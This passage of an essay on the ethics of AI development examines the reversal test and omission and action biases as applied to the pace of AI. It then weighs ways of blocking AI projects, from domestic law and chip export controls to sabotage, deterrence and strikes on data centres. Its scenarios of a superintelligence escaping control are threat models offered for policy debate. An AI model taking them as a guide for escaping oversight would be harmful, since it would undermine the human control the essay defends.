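We can apply the reversal test to the speed at which developers make AI more capable. We ask someone who opposes speeding up about slowing down, and vice versa. There are four possible pairs of answers.

| Speeding up would be | Slowing down would be | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Good | Passes |
| Good | Bad | Passes |
| Bad | Bad | Has to explain why today's pace is best |
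| Good | Good | Shows no status quo bias, but has to explain why today's pace is worse than both |

The reversal test is hardest for people who want AI development to continue just as it is. Supporters of a pause pass it easily, and so do people who want to go faster.

People who want AI development to go neither faster nor slower can't appeal to adaptation. Today's pace comes mostly from investment and competition between companies, and nothing has adapted it to human needs. People haven't learned to live with its results either, because developers who keep it up will soon produce systems that nobody has any experience of. The cost of enforcing a slowdown is a better reason to keep today's pace, but it doesn't explain why development shouldn't speed up.

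A defender of today's pace could also try to show that it is close to the best one. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which AI risk starts at 10% and halves every five years, and assumes that today's pace leads to a launch in five years. It gives the chance of reaching safe superintelligence, with a yearly background risk of 0.1% for human extinction or 0.75% for an individual's death. The figures are illustrative and assume that safety research advances at the same yearly rate in every case.

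| Launch | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 0.75% a year |
|---|---|---|
| In three years (faster) | 93.1% | 91.3% |
| In five years (today's pace) | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| In seven years (slower) | 95.5% | 91.3% |

Slowing down is better than today's pace for someone concerned with human extinction. Someone who counts only the chance that people now alive will survive to see superintelligence can oppose both speeding up and slowing down and still pass the reversal test, because today's pace is slightly better than either by that measure. But this result happens to depend on the chosen launch date, so they would need evidence that the real figures are similar.

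Nordmann's objection has some force here too. "The pace of AI" combines at least the speed of new capabilities, safety research and product releases. Someone can want faster safety research and slower progress in everything else without contradiction, so a question about the overall pace may misrepresent their view.

### Which status quo?

The test gives different results if the quantity is something other than the pace, because "the existing state of affairs" can mean several things.

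| What counts as the status quo | What keeping it involves | Status quo bias favours |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level of capability | Nobody builds anything more capable | A halt |
| Today's rate of progress | Developers keep producing more capable systems | Carrying on |
| Today's rules | Governments set no legal limit on the pace | Carrying on |

Status quo bias could make people either too hostile to AI or too relaxed about it. Someone who thinks of the status quo as a world without superintelligence will see launching one as the change, while someone used to a new model every few months will see a pause as the change.

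Supporters of a halt pass the reversal test when it is applied to pace, but have more difficulty when it is applied to capability. If they think more capable systems would be bad but don't want to withdraw some of today's, they must explain why today's level is the best one. A fairly good answer is that today's systems have caused break-ins but haven't killed everyone, while nobody knows what much more capable systems would do. But that reason would have supported a halt several years ago equally well, so they also need to explain why the danger starts above today's level. Nebel's point about cherishing existing things could help them, since a superintelligence might replace much that people value, but it doesn't help defenders of today's pace, because AI development is already replacing those things.

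Omission bias and status quo bias can favor different choices. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, used scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted, and found that people preferred inaction even when it brought change. A legislator with this bias would avoid passing an AI ban, even though the result would be a radically different world, while a developer with it might avoid launching. Omission bias can therefore lead people to restrain AI or leave it alone, depending on whose decision they have in mind.

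### A double reversal for AI

Suppose someone opposes both faster and slower AI development. An earthquake then destroys chip factories and halves the pace, and governments can restore it with a permanent research programme that doubles it. She supports the programme. Later, the factories are about to reopen, which will raise the pace to twice today's if the programme continues. If she would still keep the programme, she has a reason to support speeding up AI development today.

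In the reversed example, a new training method raises the pace to 2, and governments can bring it back to 1 by capping computing power. If she supports the cap, the next question is whether governments should keep it when the gains from the new method run out and the pace, with the cap still in place, falls to a half. If she would keep it, she has a reason to support slowing down today.

| Research programme | Cap on computing power | What her answers suggest |
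|---|---|---|
| Keep | Lift | She would prefer a faster pace |
| End | Keep | She would prefer a slower pace |
| End | Lift | She prefers today's pace and still has to explain why |
| Keep | Keep | She prefers to leave things alone |

In the last row, the double reversal test gives her a reason to speed up and a reason to slow down, which can't both be good advice. Her answers have little to do with the pace of AI. Bostrom and Ord's water supply example has the same problem, since someone might leave the treatment in place just because reversing it would require action. A better test would include asking her what she would do if the programme and the cap expired unless governments renewed them. If her answers change, she was probably responding to the default.

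The pace of AI also differs from intelligence in that its effects accumulate. Doctors could perhaps reverse the treatment at any time, but after several years at double the pace, somebody may have launched a superintelligence that nobody can shut down. That is a reason other than bias to be more careful about keeping the programme than about keeping the cap.

### Whether omission bias explains the opposition

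Omission bias could lead people to oppose superintelligence because they blame developers for deaths from a launch but don't blame anyone for deaths from delay. A defender of building might argue that this is the only reason people oppose it, but the bias changes a person's decision only if they believe that launching is at least as safe as waiting. If waiting carries a 10% risk, someone with the same limit as the average parent in the second vaccine experiment would reject any launch with a risk above 5.5%, so the bias would change their decision for risks between 5.5% and 10%. Someone who puts the launch risk at 20% would oppose the launch without any bias.

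The word "bias" also implies that the distinction between acts and omissions is a mistake. Spranca and colleagues say they assume there is no moral difference in the cases they tested, relying on arguments by Jonathan Bennett and others. Their experiments show that people make the distinction but can't show that it is mistaken. If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, as Quinn and Woollard argue, some of the opposition to a launch is a correct moral judgement.

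Even so, their view doesn't excuse every answer in the experiments. John wanted to make his opponent ill in both endings, so Quinn would allow that he may be equally wicked in both. In the vaccine experiment, the vaccine and the flu put the same child at risk, so the child would be better off with whichever risk is smaller. Ritov and Baron argue that refusing the safer option goes against the interests of the people it is meant to protect.

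A launch resembles the vaccine only for people whose own risk it would reduce. In the earlier example, launching now instead of in ten years greatly reduces the heart patient's risk of dying, so opposing the launch for his sake would be like refusing him the vaccine. But launching now raises the healthy 25-year-old's risk, and she can object to that without omission bias. The students in the vaccine experiment also cared about this difference, since they accepted far more risk when the vaccine would kill only children who were going to die anyway.

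Polls can't yet show how much of the public's opposition comes from omission bias. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72% of American voters wanted to slow down AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Most voters therefore wanted the pace to change, so they pass the reversal test on that question. Even if slowing down had received the full status quo advantage that Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured, their formula implies that about 66% would have chosen it under neutral wording.

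In a Gallup survey published in 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant slower development, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if this meant fewer rules. But the question did not mention deaths that faster development might prevent. A survey could test for omission bias by giving people a risk from launching and a risk from waiting, as in the vaccine experiments, and then swapping the two numbers.

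### A bias towards action

Some people are instead biased toward action. Ritov and Baron mention earlier research in which people judged that someone in a position of responsibility should act. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) found that people who didn't know how a decision would turn out thought it better to change a production process than to leave it alone. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov report that people always judged an act worse than an omission when it led to the worse result, but this difference shrank or reversed when it led to the better one. Someone who expects a launch to succeed may therefore give its developer more credit than they would for a good decision to wait.

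The best-known field study of action bias, *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007) by Michael Bar-Eli, Ilana Ritov and colleagues, analysed 286 penalty kicks. Goalkeepers stayed in the centre only 6% of the time, although they saved about a third of the penalties when they did, compared with about 13% when they jumped. The researchers suggest that goalkeepers feel worse about letting in a goal while standing still, because everyone expects them to jump. But the save rate for staying in the centre is based on only about 18 kicks, and players would soon aim elsewhere if goalkeepers stayed there more often.

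A developer is under similar pressure. Its investors and employees expect it to build things, and it has to explain delays to them more often than releases. A developer that thinks of today's deaths as a continuing loss may be especially reluctant to wait. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (2002), Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues found that if a football team had lost its previous match, people expected its coach to feel more regret about doing nothing than about making a change.

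None of these studies tested AI developers, so a bias towards action among them is a reasonable suspicion rather than a finding. The same is true of omission bias among their critics. Anyone who dismisses the critics' judgement because they are probably biased should be equally suspicious of the developers' judgement.

*The omission strategy* instead proposes that people choose omissions because they know others will condemn them less for failing to act than for acting. Fear of blame could make a developer hold back a product that might injure a few customers. But like the threat of legal liability, it would do much less to prevent a launch that might kill everyone, because no one would be left to blame or sue the developer.

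Two choices could show whether a person prefers action or inaction. Suppose somebody else has set an AI system to launch at midnight unless a developer cancels the timer, while an identical system will launch only if the developer presses a button. A developer who favours launching should let the timer run and press the button, and one who opposes it should cancel the timer and leave the button alone. A developer who would leave both alone prefers inaction, perhaps from bias or from a considered belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Cancelling the timer and pressing the button would be much harder to justify.

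## Stopping others by law, denial or force

Most people would say that a man who holds back a strong swimmer while a child drowns has harmed the child, not just failed to rescue her, even though he never touched her. Someone who blocks a superintelligence that would have cured dying patients seems to be in the same position. Unlike someone who only declines to build it, the blocker can't tell the patients that everyone else is still free to do so.

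### Preventing a rescue

Not every account of doing and allowing harm leads to this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot counted removing a barrier to harm as allowing the harm. If A's project is a barrier between a patient and his heart disease, then on her view C's law against the project only allows the disease to kill him.

The opposite answer follows from the test Kagan criticised, which asks whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. Without C, the project would have gone ahead and the patient would have lived. But by this test, C would be excused if another government was ready to pass the same law. That excuse is no better than that of Howard-Snyder's assassin, who had a second gunman waiting to shoot.

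Ownership may also affect whether an act counts as doing harm. Woollard (2024) discusses the removal of barriers in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*. On her account, removing a barrier can count as doing harm if the barrier belongs to the victim. A government that confiscates a patient's medicine therefore harms him. If it stops a company from finishing an AI system, it takes something from the company, but the patient never owned the system.

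In 1999 the philosopher Matthew Hanser proposed a separate category for preventing people from being saved. He considered this a way of doing harm, but no harder to justify than letting someone die. Suppose a runaway car is heading for a cliff and a rock in the road will stop it. A driver taking medicine to five dying people can get past only by dislodging the rock. Hanser's view is that the driver may dislodge it, but may not run a person over to reach the five.

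Hanser concentrated on cases like the rock, where nobody else is attempting a rescue. But when C blocks A, two people have a complaint, because the patient loses a cure and A loses the freedom to provide it. Hanser also held that someone prevents a rescue only if it would otherwise have happened. If A's system would have killed the patient along with everyone else, C has not deprived the patient of a cure.

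Barry, Lindauer and Øverland tested how ordinary people classify such cases in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*. In each of two experiments, 240 Americans read one version of a story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. Depending on the version, John pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that stops Tom from escaping. When people had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm", their answers about the last two versions fell between their answers about the first two.

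The second experiment offered "enabling harm" as another choice. When John couldn't have known about Tom, 63% said that removing the rock enabled harm. When he knew about Tom and could easily have left the rock alone, only 37% said so, and one fewer person chose "doing harm". Only 30 people read each version, so these percentages are rough. In a third experiment, on compensation, people treated an enabler who was to blame more like someone who does harm, and an innocent enabler more like someone who allows it.

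C is not much like either version of John. C knows about the dying patients but also believes that leaving A's project alone could kill everyone. Still, if people see enabling as a category of its own, C can't settle what it owes the patients by insisting that heart disease killed them.

### When the rescuer is also a threat

C can reply that A is endangering people and that stopping A defends third parties. Under most moral theories, a bystander may use force to protect a stranger. The force must be necessary, must not do far more harm than it prevents, and should fall on whoever is responsible for the threat.

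Suppose a motorboat is racing through a crowd of swimmers to save a drowning man. A lifeguard who stops the boat protects the swimmers but leaves the man to drown. She is defending the swimmers if the boat will probably kill several of them, but obstructing a rescue if it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting anyone.

In the earlier example, a ten-year ban would likewise defend the healthy 25-year-old but deprive the heart patient of a rescue. If the AI risk were 1% instead of 10%, and research still cut it to a quarter of that, waiting would raise even the 25-year-old's chance of dying, from 1% to about 1.25%. C would then be obstructing a rescue for almost everyone alive, although it might still be protecting future generations.

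C also can't justify the patient's loss as self-defence or defence of others, because the patient threatens nobody. His loss is a side effect that C has to justify by the lives it protects. If Hanser is right, this loss needs about as much justification as letting the patient die. C may need a much stronger justification for coercing people, depending on how it blocks them.

### From refusing to sell to bombing

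The methods of blocking range from a supplier that won't sell to a government that drops bombs.

| Method | What the blocker takes, and from whom | Authority | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding one's own goods | Chips, money or labour, from a customer | Ownership | The customer turns to a less careful supplier |
| Domestic law | Freedom to build, from companies and researchers at home | A legislature, with courts to hear appeals | Work moves abroad |
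| Export controls | Trade, from foreign buyers and their suppliers | National law, on which the buyers have no vote | The buyers develop their own chips and expect hostility |
| Sanctions | Trade and money, from named people or a whole country | National law or the UN Security Council | Hardship for people with no part in the project |
| Sabotage | Equipment, and sometimes lives | Often none that the saboteur will state in public | Retaliation, and damage that spreads beyond the target |
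| Military strikes | Equipment and lives | A disputed claim of self-defence, or the UN Security Council | War |

A supplier that refuses to sell its chips for a dangerous project is close to an abstainer, because it is declining to contribute and the developer had no claim on the chips. If no other supplier exists, the refusal is more like blocking, but the supplier still doesn't threaten to punish anyone.

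Domestic law threatens punishment, but it has the clearest authority of the coercive methods. Carlsmith points out that governments exist partly to solve coordination problems that private companies won't solve alone. He would make it illegal to continue with dangerous AI until a neutral body certified that it met clear safety standards. He wants developers to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The certifying body needn't control the system, just as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them.

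A patient in Brazil has no vote on an American law blocking advanced AI, which could deny him a cure, or on an American launch that might kill him. Lack of consent from foreigners is therefore a reason to involve other countries in the decision, but it doesn't favour launching over blocking.

Sanctions can harm people who have little to do with AI. Freezing the bank accounts of a developer's owners mostly affects people responsible for the project, but cutting off a country's trade also hurts shopkeepers and nurses, who may have no influence over what the country's laboratories do. Sanctions can still be better than force because governments can lift them. The UN imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015.

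### Chip controls as coercion

Export controls combine withholding with interference. When the United States bars American companies from selling chips to China, it withholds goods that its own citizens make, whether or not those companies agree. But its rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they can stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from selling to a Chinese customer. In that case, the United States interferes in trade between two foreign parties.

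The controls don't have a single consistent purpose. The United States introduced broad restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened some and loosened others. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. By November 2026 the United States was tightening its technology restrictions again.

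The December decision makes the controls hard to justify as a defence of humanity. If a chip is dangerous in a Chinese data centre, giving the American government a quarter of the price doesn't make it safe. The United States also lets its own developers buy the best chips available. Such controls may protect American security, but defending the world from superintelligence would require restraining the leading projects first, and many of those are American.

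The November 2025 draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is more even-handed. Its members would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. They would keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. They could still run existing systems and develop specialised AI for uses such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery. A ban that allows these uses would deprive patients of much less.

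Countries that refused to join would lose access to the chips and factories that could lead to unsupervised superintelligence. The draft's sponsors see this as protection for everyone, but it also pressures reluctant countries to sign. Carlsmith observes that the meaning of "voluntary" becomes unclear when governments use both rewards and penalties. A hospital in a country that stays out might lose computing that an identical hospital in a member country could use, although neither is trying to build superintelligence.

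### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Sometimes a threat is enough to stop a project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of this kind called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by attacking data centres if necessary. Each state would expect this and so would not try. The name deliberately resembles mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

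Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary for RAND, a policy research organisation. An important difference is that a country can wait until it has been attacked before carrying out a threat of nuclear retaliation, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, while spies and analysts are still guessing how advanced it is.

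An illustrative calculation shows how often they could guess wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to complete a dangerous system. Intelligence agencies detect 90% of real cases but raise a false alarm in 10% of the others. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the danger is real is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1)

or about 32%. A state that attacked at every alarm would be attacking a harmless project about two thirds of the time. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, although inspectors had been in the country only days before.

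Carlsmith's first impression is that deterrence by sabotage would be "dangerously unstable", partly because it fails if a country learns to protect its projects. But he considers it a serious advantage that such deterrence could develop from existing rivalries without a treaty. The threat of sabotage could deter even governments that distrust one another too much to sign one.

Experts also disagree about whether states would actually attack. Patell and Guest note that Hendrycks and colleagues consider preventive conflict very likely, while Burdette and colleagues consider it unlikely. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, the threat of attack is more believable and so deters more, but the danger of war is also greater.

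Patell and Guest add that a state might attack because it fears a rival's dominance, even if the rival could never achieve it. The rival's government might not control the project. After DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power. A private developer could therefore provoke an attack on its country even if the government hadn't asked it to build anything.

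### Enforcement in the 2025 draft agreement

The draft agreement would explicitly permit states to attack. Article XII lets a member take "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that any state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to start. These actions could include sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must follow measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must publish its reasons and say what would end the operation. It may not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.

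These are sensible limits, but three other terms weaken them. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits aims at superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the limit. A country that secretly trained a model of that size could therefore face military action even if it only wanted a better chatbot. The paper defends the low limit on the grounds that nobody knows which scale is dangerous and that better methods keep making smaller training runs more capable.

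The review of attacks is also weak. An Executive Council decides afterwards whether an attack was justified, but its first members would be the United States and China, and it decides by consensus. As drafted, either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Surprise inspections also need consensus, so the two most powerful members could refuse inspections that might show an attack was unnecessary.

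Members of the treaty promise not to treat justified attacks as acts of aggression, but a nuclear-armed country that never signed could regard a strike on its data centres as the start of a war. The paper accepts this danger of escalation and makes force a last resort. It argues that writing force into the treaty gives a clear warning, which makes a strike less likely to be needed, even against a government that wrongly believes superintelligence would help it.

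Yudkowsky and Soares also want a worldwide treaty, backed by force if warnings and diplomacy fail to stop a country from building a dangerous data centre. They would accept a strike even on a country with nuclear weapons, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. They cite the Second World War as evidence that humanity can make such an effort. By Carlsmith's account of their example, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people. But the Allies were fighting countries that had already invaded their neighbours, and a strike on a data centre is much harder to justify because it would respond to something that hasn't happened yet.

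### The ethics of preventive war

International lawyers often begin discussions of first strikes with the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said that self-defence justified an attack only if the need was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer thought this was too strict. He would let a state strike first if an enemy clearly intends to injure it, is actively preparing to do so, and would become much more dangerous with time. He thought Israel's first strike in 1967 met this standard, but he rejected wars fought merely to stop a rival from growing stronger.

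Of Walzer's conditions for a preemptive strike, superintelligence most easily meets the third, that waiting would greatly increase the risk. There is no visible warning like an army gathering at a border, and if the system escapes control on its first day, the last chance to stop it comes before it has harmed anyone. The first condition, an evident intent to injure, is much harder to meet because developers intend to cure diseases or make money. Intent matters less when defending third parties, since a lifeguard may stop a reckless boat driver who means well. But when developers intend no harm, anyone who blocks them needs much better evidence that the project is dangerous.

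David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004) argues that giving every state a right to preventive war would lead to too many wars, because two rivals could each see the other's preparations as a reason to attack first. Luban makes an exception for attacks on rogue states with a record of aggression. His objection applies strongly to AI, since both the United States and China have companies trying to build more capable systems. A right to bomb data centres because they might produce superintelligence would allow each country to attack the other.

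Luban's exception may not help much with AI. A state's past aggression is some evidence of how it would use a weapon, but a peaceful democracy could also lose control of a superintelligence. A rule for AI would have to depend on what a project is doing and apply equally to the country that enforces it.

### The people in the data centre

Even if a strike on a data centre is likely to save lives, it may kill people who have done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets. Jeff McMahan raised this problem in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006) about soldiers whose government is planning an aggressive war. They may know nothing of the plan and have done nothing to advance it. The centre's cleaners and security guards are in a similar position, and its engineers may believe that they are saving lives.

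McMahan's work on self-defence suggests that AI engineers could be liable to defensive force even if they mean well. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car swerves towards a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but McMahan thinks the pedestrian is morally permitted to kill him in self-defence, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. Many AI engineers have heard their own companies' leaders describe far larger risks from AI. By this reasoning, an engineer who knowingly helps launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone could be liable too.

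But the driver's car really is about to hit someone, whereas an attacker who bombs a data centre usually knows only that the system might be deadly. If the system would have been safe, the engineers were threatening nobody, and the attacker has killed people who were about to provide a cure. If the chance of disaster was 10%, this would be true nine times out of ten. If imposing a risk were enough to make the engineers liable to attack, the driver would also have been liable while his car was still under control.

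Anyone using force to block AI development should therefore aim at equipment and give people time to leave. The draft agreement asks states to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That exception could be large, because a warning also gives a developer time to move or copy its system. Engineers arrested under domestic law lose their freedom for a while, but a court can release them if the government was wrong.

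### When the cure is worse

Suppose an intervention delays a dangerous project by a year. At the illustrative rates used earlier for a developer's refusal, the delay averts 1 percentage point of AI risk and forgoes 0.1 points of other risk reduction. That is a net reduction of 0.9 points, so the intervention raises total risk if it adds more than that through conflict. The table assumes that a great-power war would have a 10% chance of ending humanity.

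| Chance that the intervention works | Fall in risk before counting conflict | Added chance of war that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 points | 9% |
| 50% | 0.45 points | 4.5% |
| 20% | 0.18 points | 1.8% |

An export control that works only half the time could easily pass this test, since it probably raises the chance of war by much less than 4.5 percentage points, but a strike on another nuclear power's data centres could easily fail. The test is harder to pass if it counts deaths as well as extinction. A fall of 0.9 points saves about 74 million expected lives among people now alive. The strike would cancel that gain if it made a war that killed a billion people 7.4 percentage points more likely, even if humanity was certain to survive.

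Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the first number. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone and a strike would prevent it permanently, the strike averts nearly 100 percentage points of risk, and even a substantial chance of nuclear war is worth accepting. But a government can rebuild a bombed data centre, so the strike averts that much risk only if something keeps the government from trying again.

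An attack can also make the target more determined to build. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike increased Saddam Hussein's commitment to nuclear weapons and led to a secret programme, though supporters of preventive strikes often count it as a success. A developer that rebuilt underground might take fewer precautions and refuse inspectors. In the example, if this made its next system 0.9 points riskier, it would cancel the benefit of a year's delay, even if the attack did not start a war.

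### Power in the hands of the enforcers

Besides risking war, enforcement could bring about the concentration of power that worries Carlsmith. A national regulator can judge a company's safety without passing its secrets to competitors, but no equally neutral body exists for the United States and China. If Chinese officials helped review an American system, the US government would expect the system's methods to reach Chinese laboratories. Governments might avoid this problem by combining their projects or letting one country dominate the rest, but either would greatly concentrate power.

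Restrictions on research would add to the danger. Inspectors can find a large data centre by its buildings and electricity use, but a new algorithm could come from a few people with ordinary computers. Carlsmith thinks that being highly confident nobody anywhere was doing such work would require surveillance much scarier than monitoring chips. That surveillance could also outlast its original purpose, since a government can use anything that thorough to find its political opponents.

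Supporters of the draft agreement reply that unrestricted development concentrates power even more. They estimate that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people could control the most powerful technology on Earth. This is a good reason to want some public control, but it doesn't show that any particular enforcer would be safer. A country that used overwhelming military power to stop everyone else's AI could itself become dangerous.

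A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so its added risk has to be subtracted from the same 0.9 points as the risk from war. Carlsmith also warns that democracies could lose ground to authoritarian countries if they restrain their own companies more effectively than those countries restrain theirs. Anyone who recommends enforcement has to consider who would hold the power to enforce at first and who would hold it in ten or twenty years.

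### What a blocker has to justify

A blocker makes others follow its judgement, so it should show them evidence that they can examine and challenge, whereas an abstainer can act on a hunch and keep its reasons to itself. The blocker also needs authority over the people it coerces, or at least an emergency serious enough to excuse acting without it. More damaging methods require stronger evidence. A reasonable fear might justify an inspection or a short halt under a law that allows appeals, but it wouldn't justify killing engineers in another country.

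Anyone who blocks an AI project also has to show that milder measures would fail. A government has no good reason to ban a project if requiring outside tests would protect people, or to bomb it if withholding chips would stop it. The government should say in advance what evidence would end the restriction, and let someone else judge whether that evidence exists.

A government that bans superintelligence also owes something to the patients it might have saved. The government could exempt medical AI that doesn't bring superintelligence closer, pay for research into the same diseases, and use the delay to make a later launch safer. If it bans superintelligence in the name of saving lives but does none of these things, it leaves those patients to bear most of the burden of protecting everyone else.
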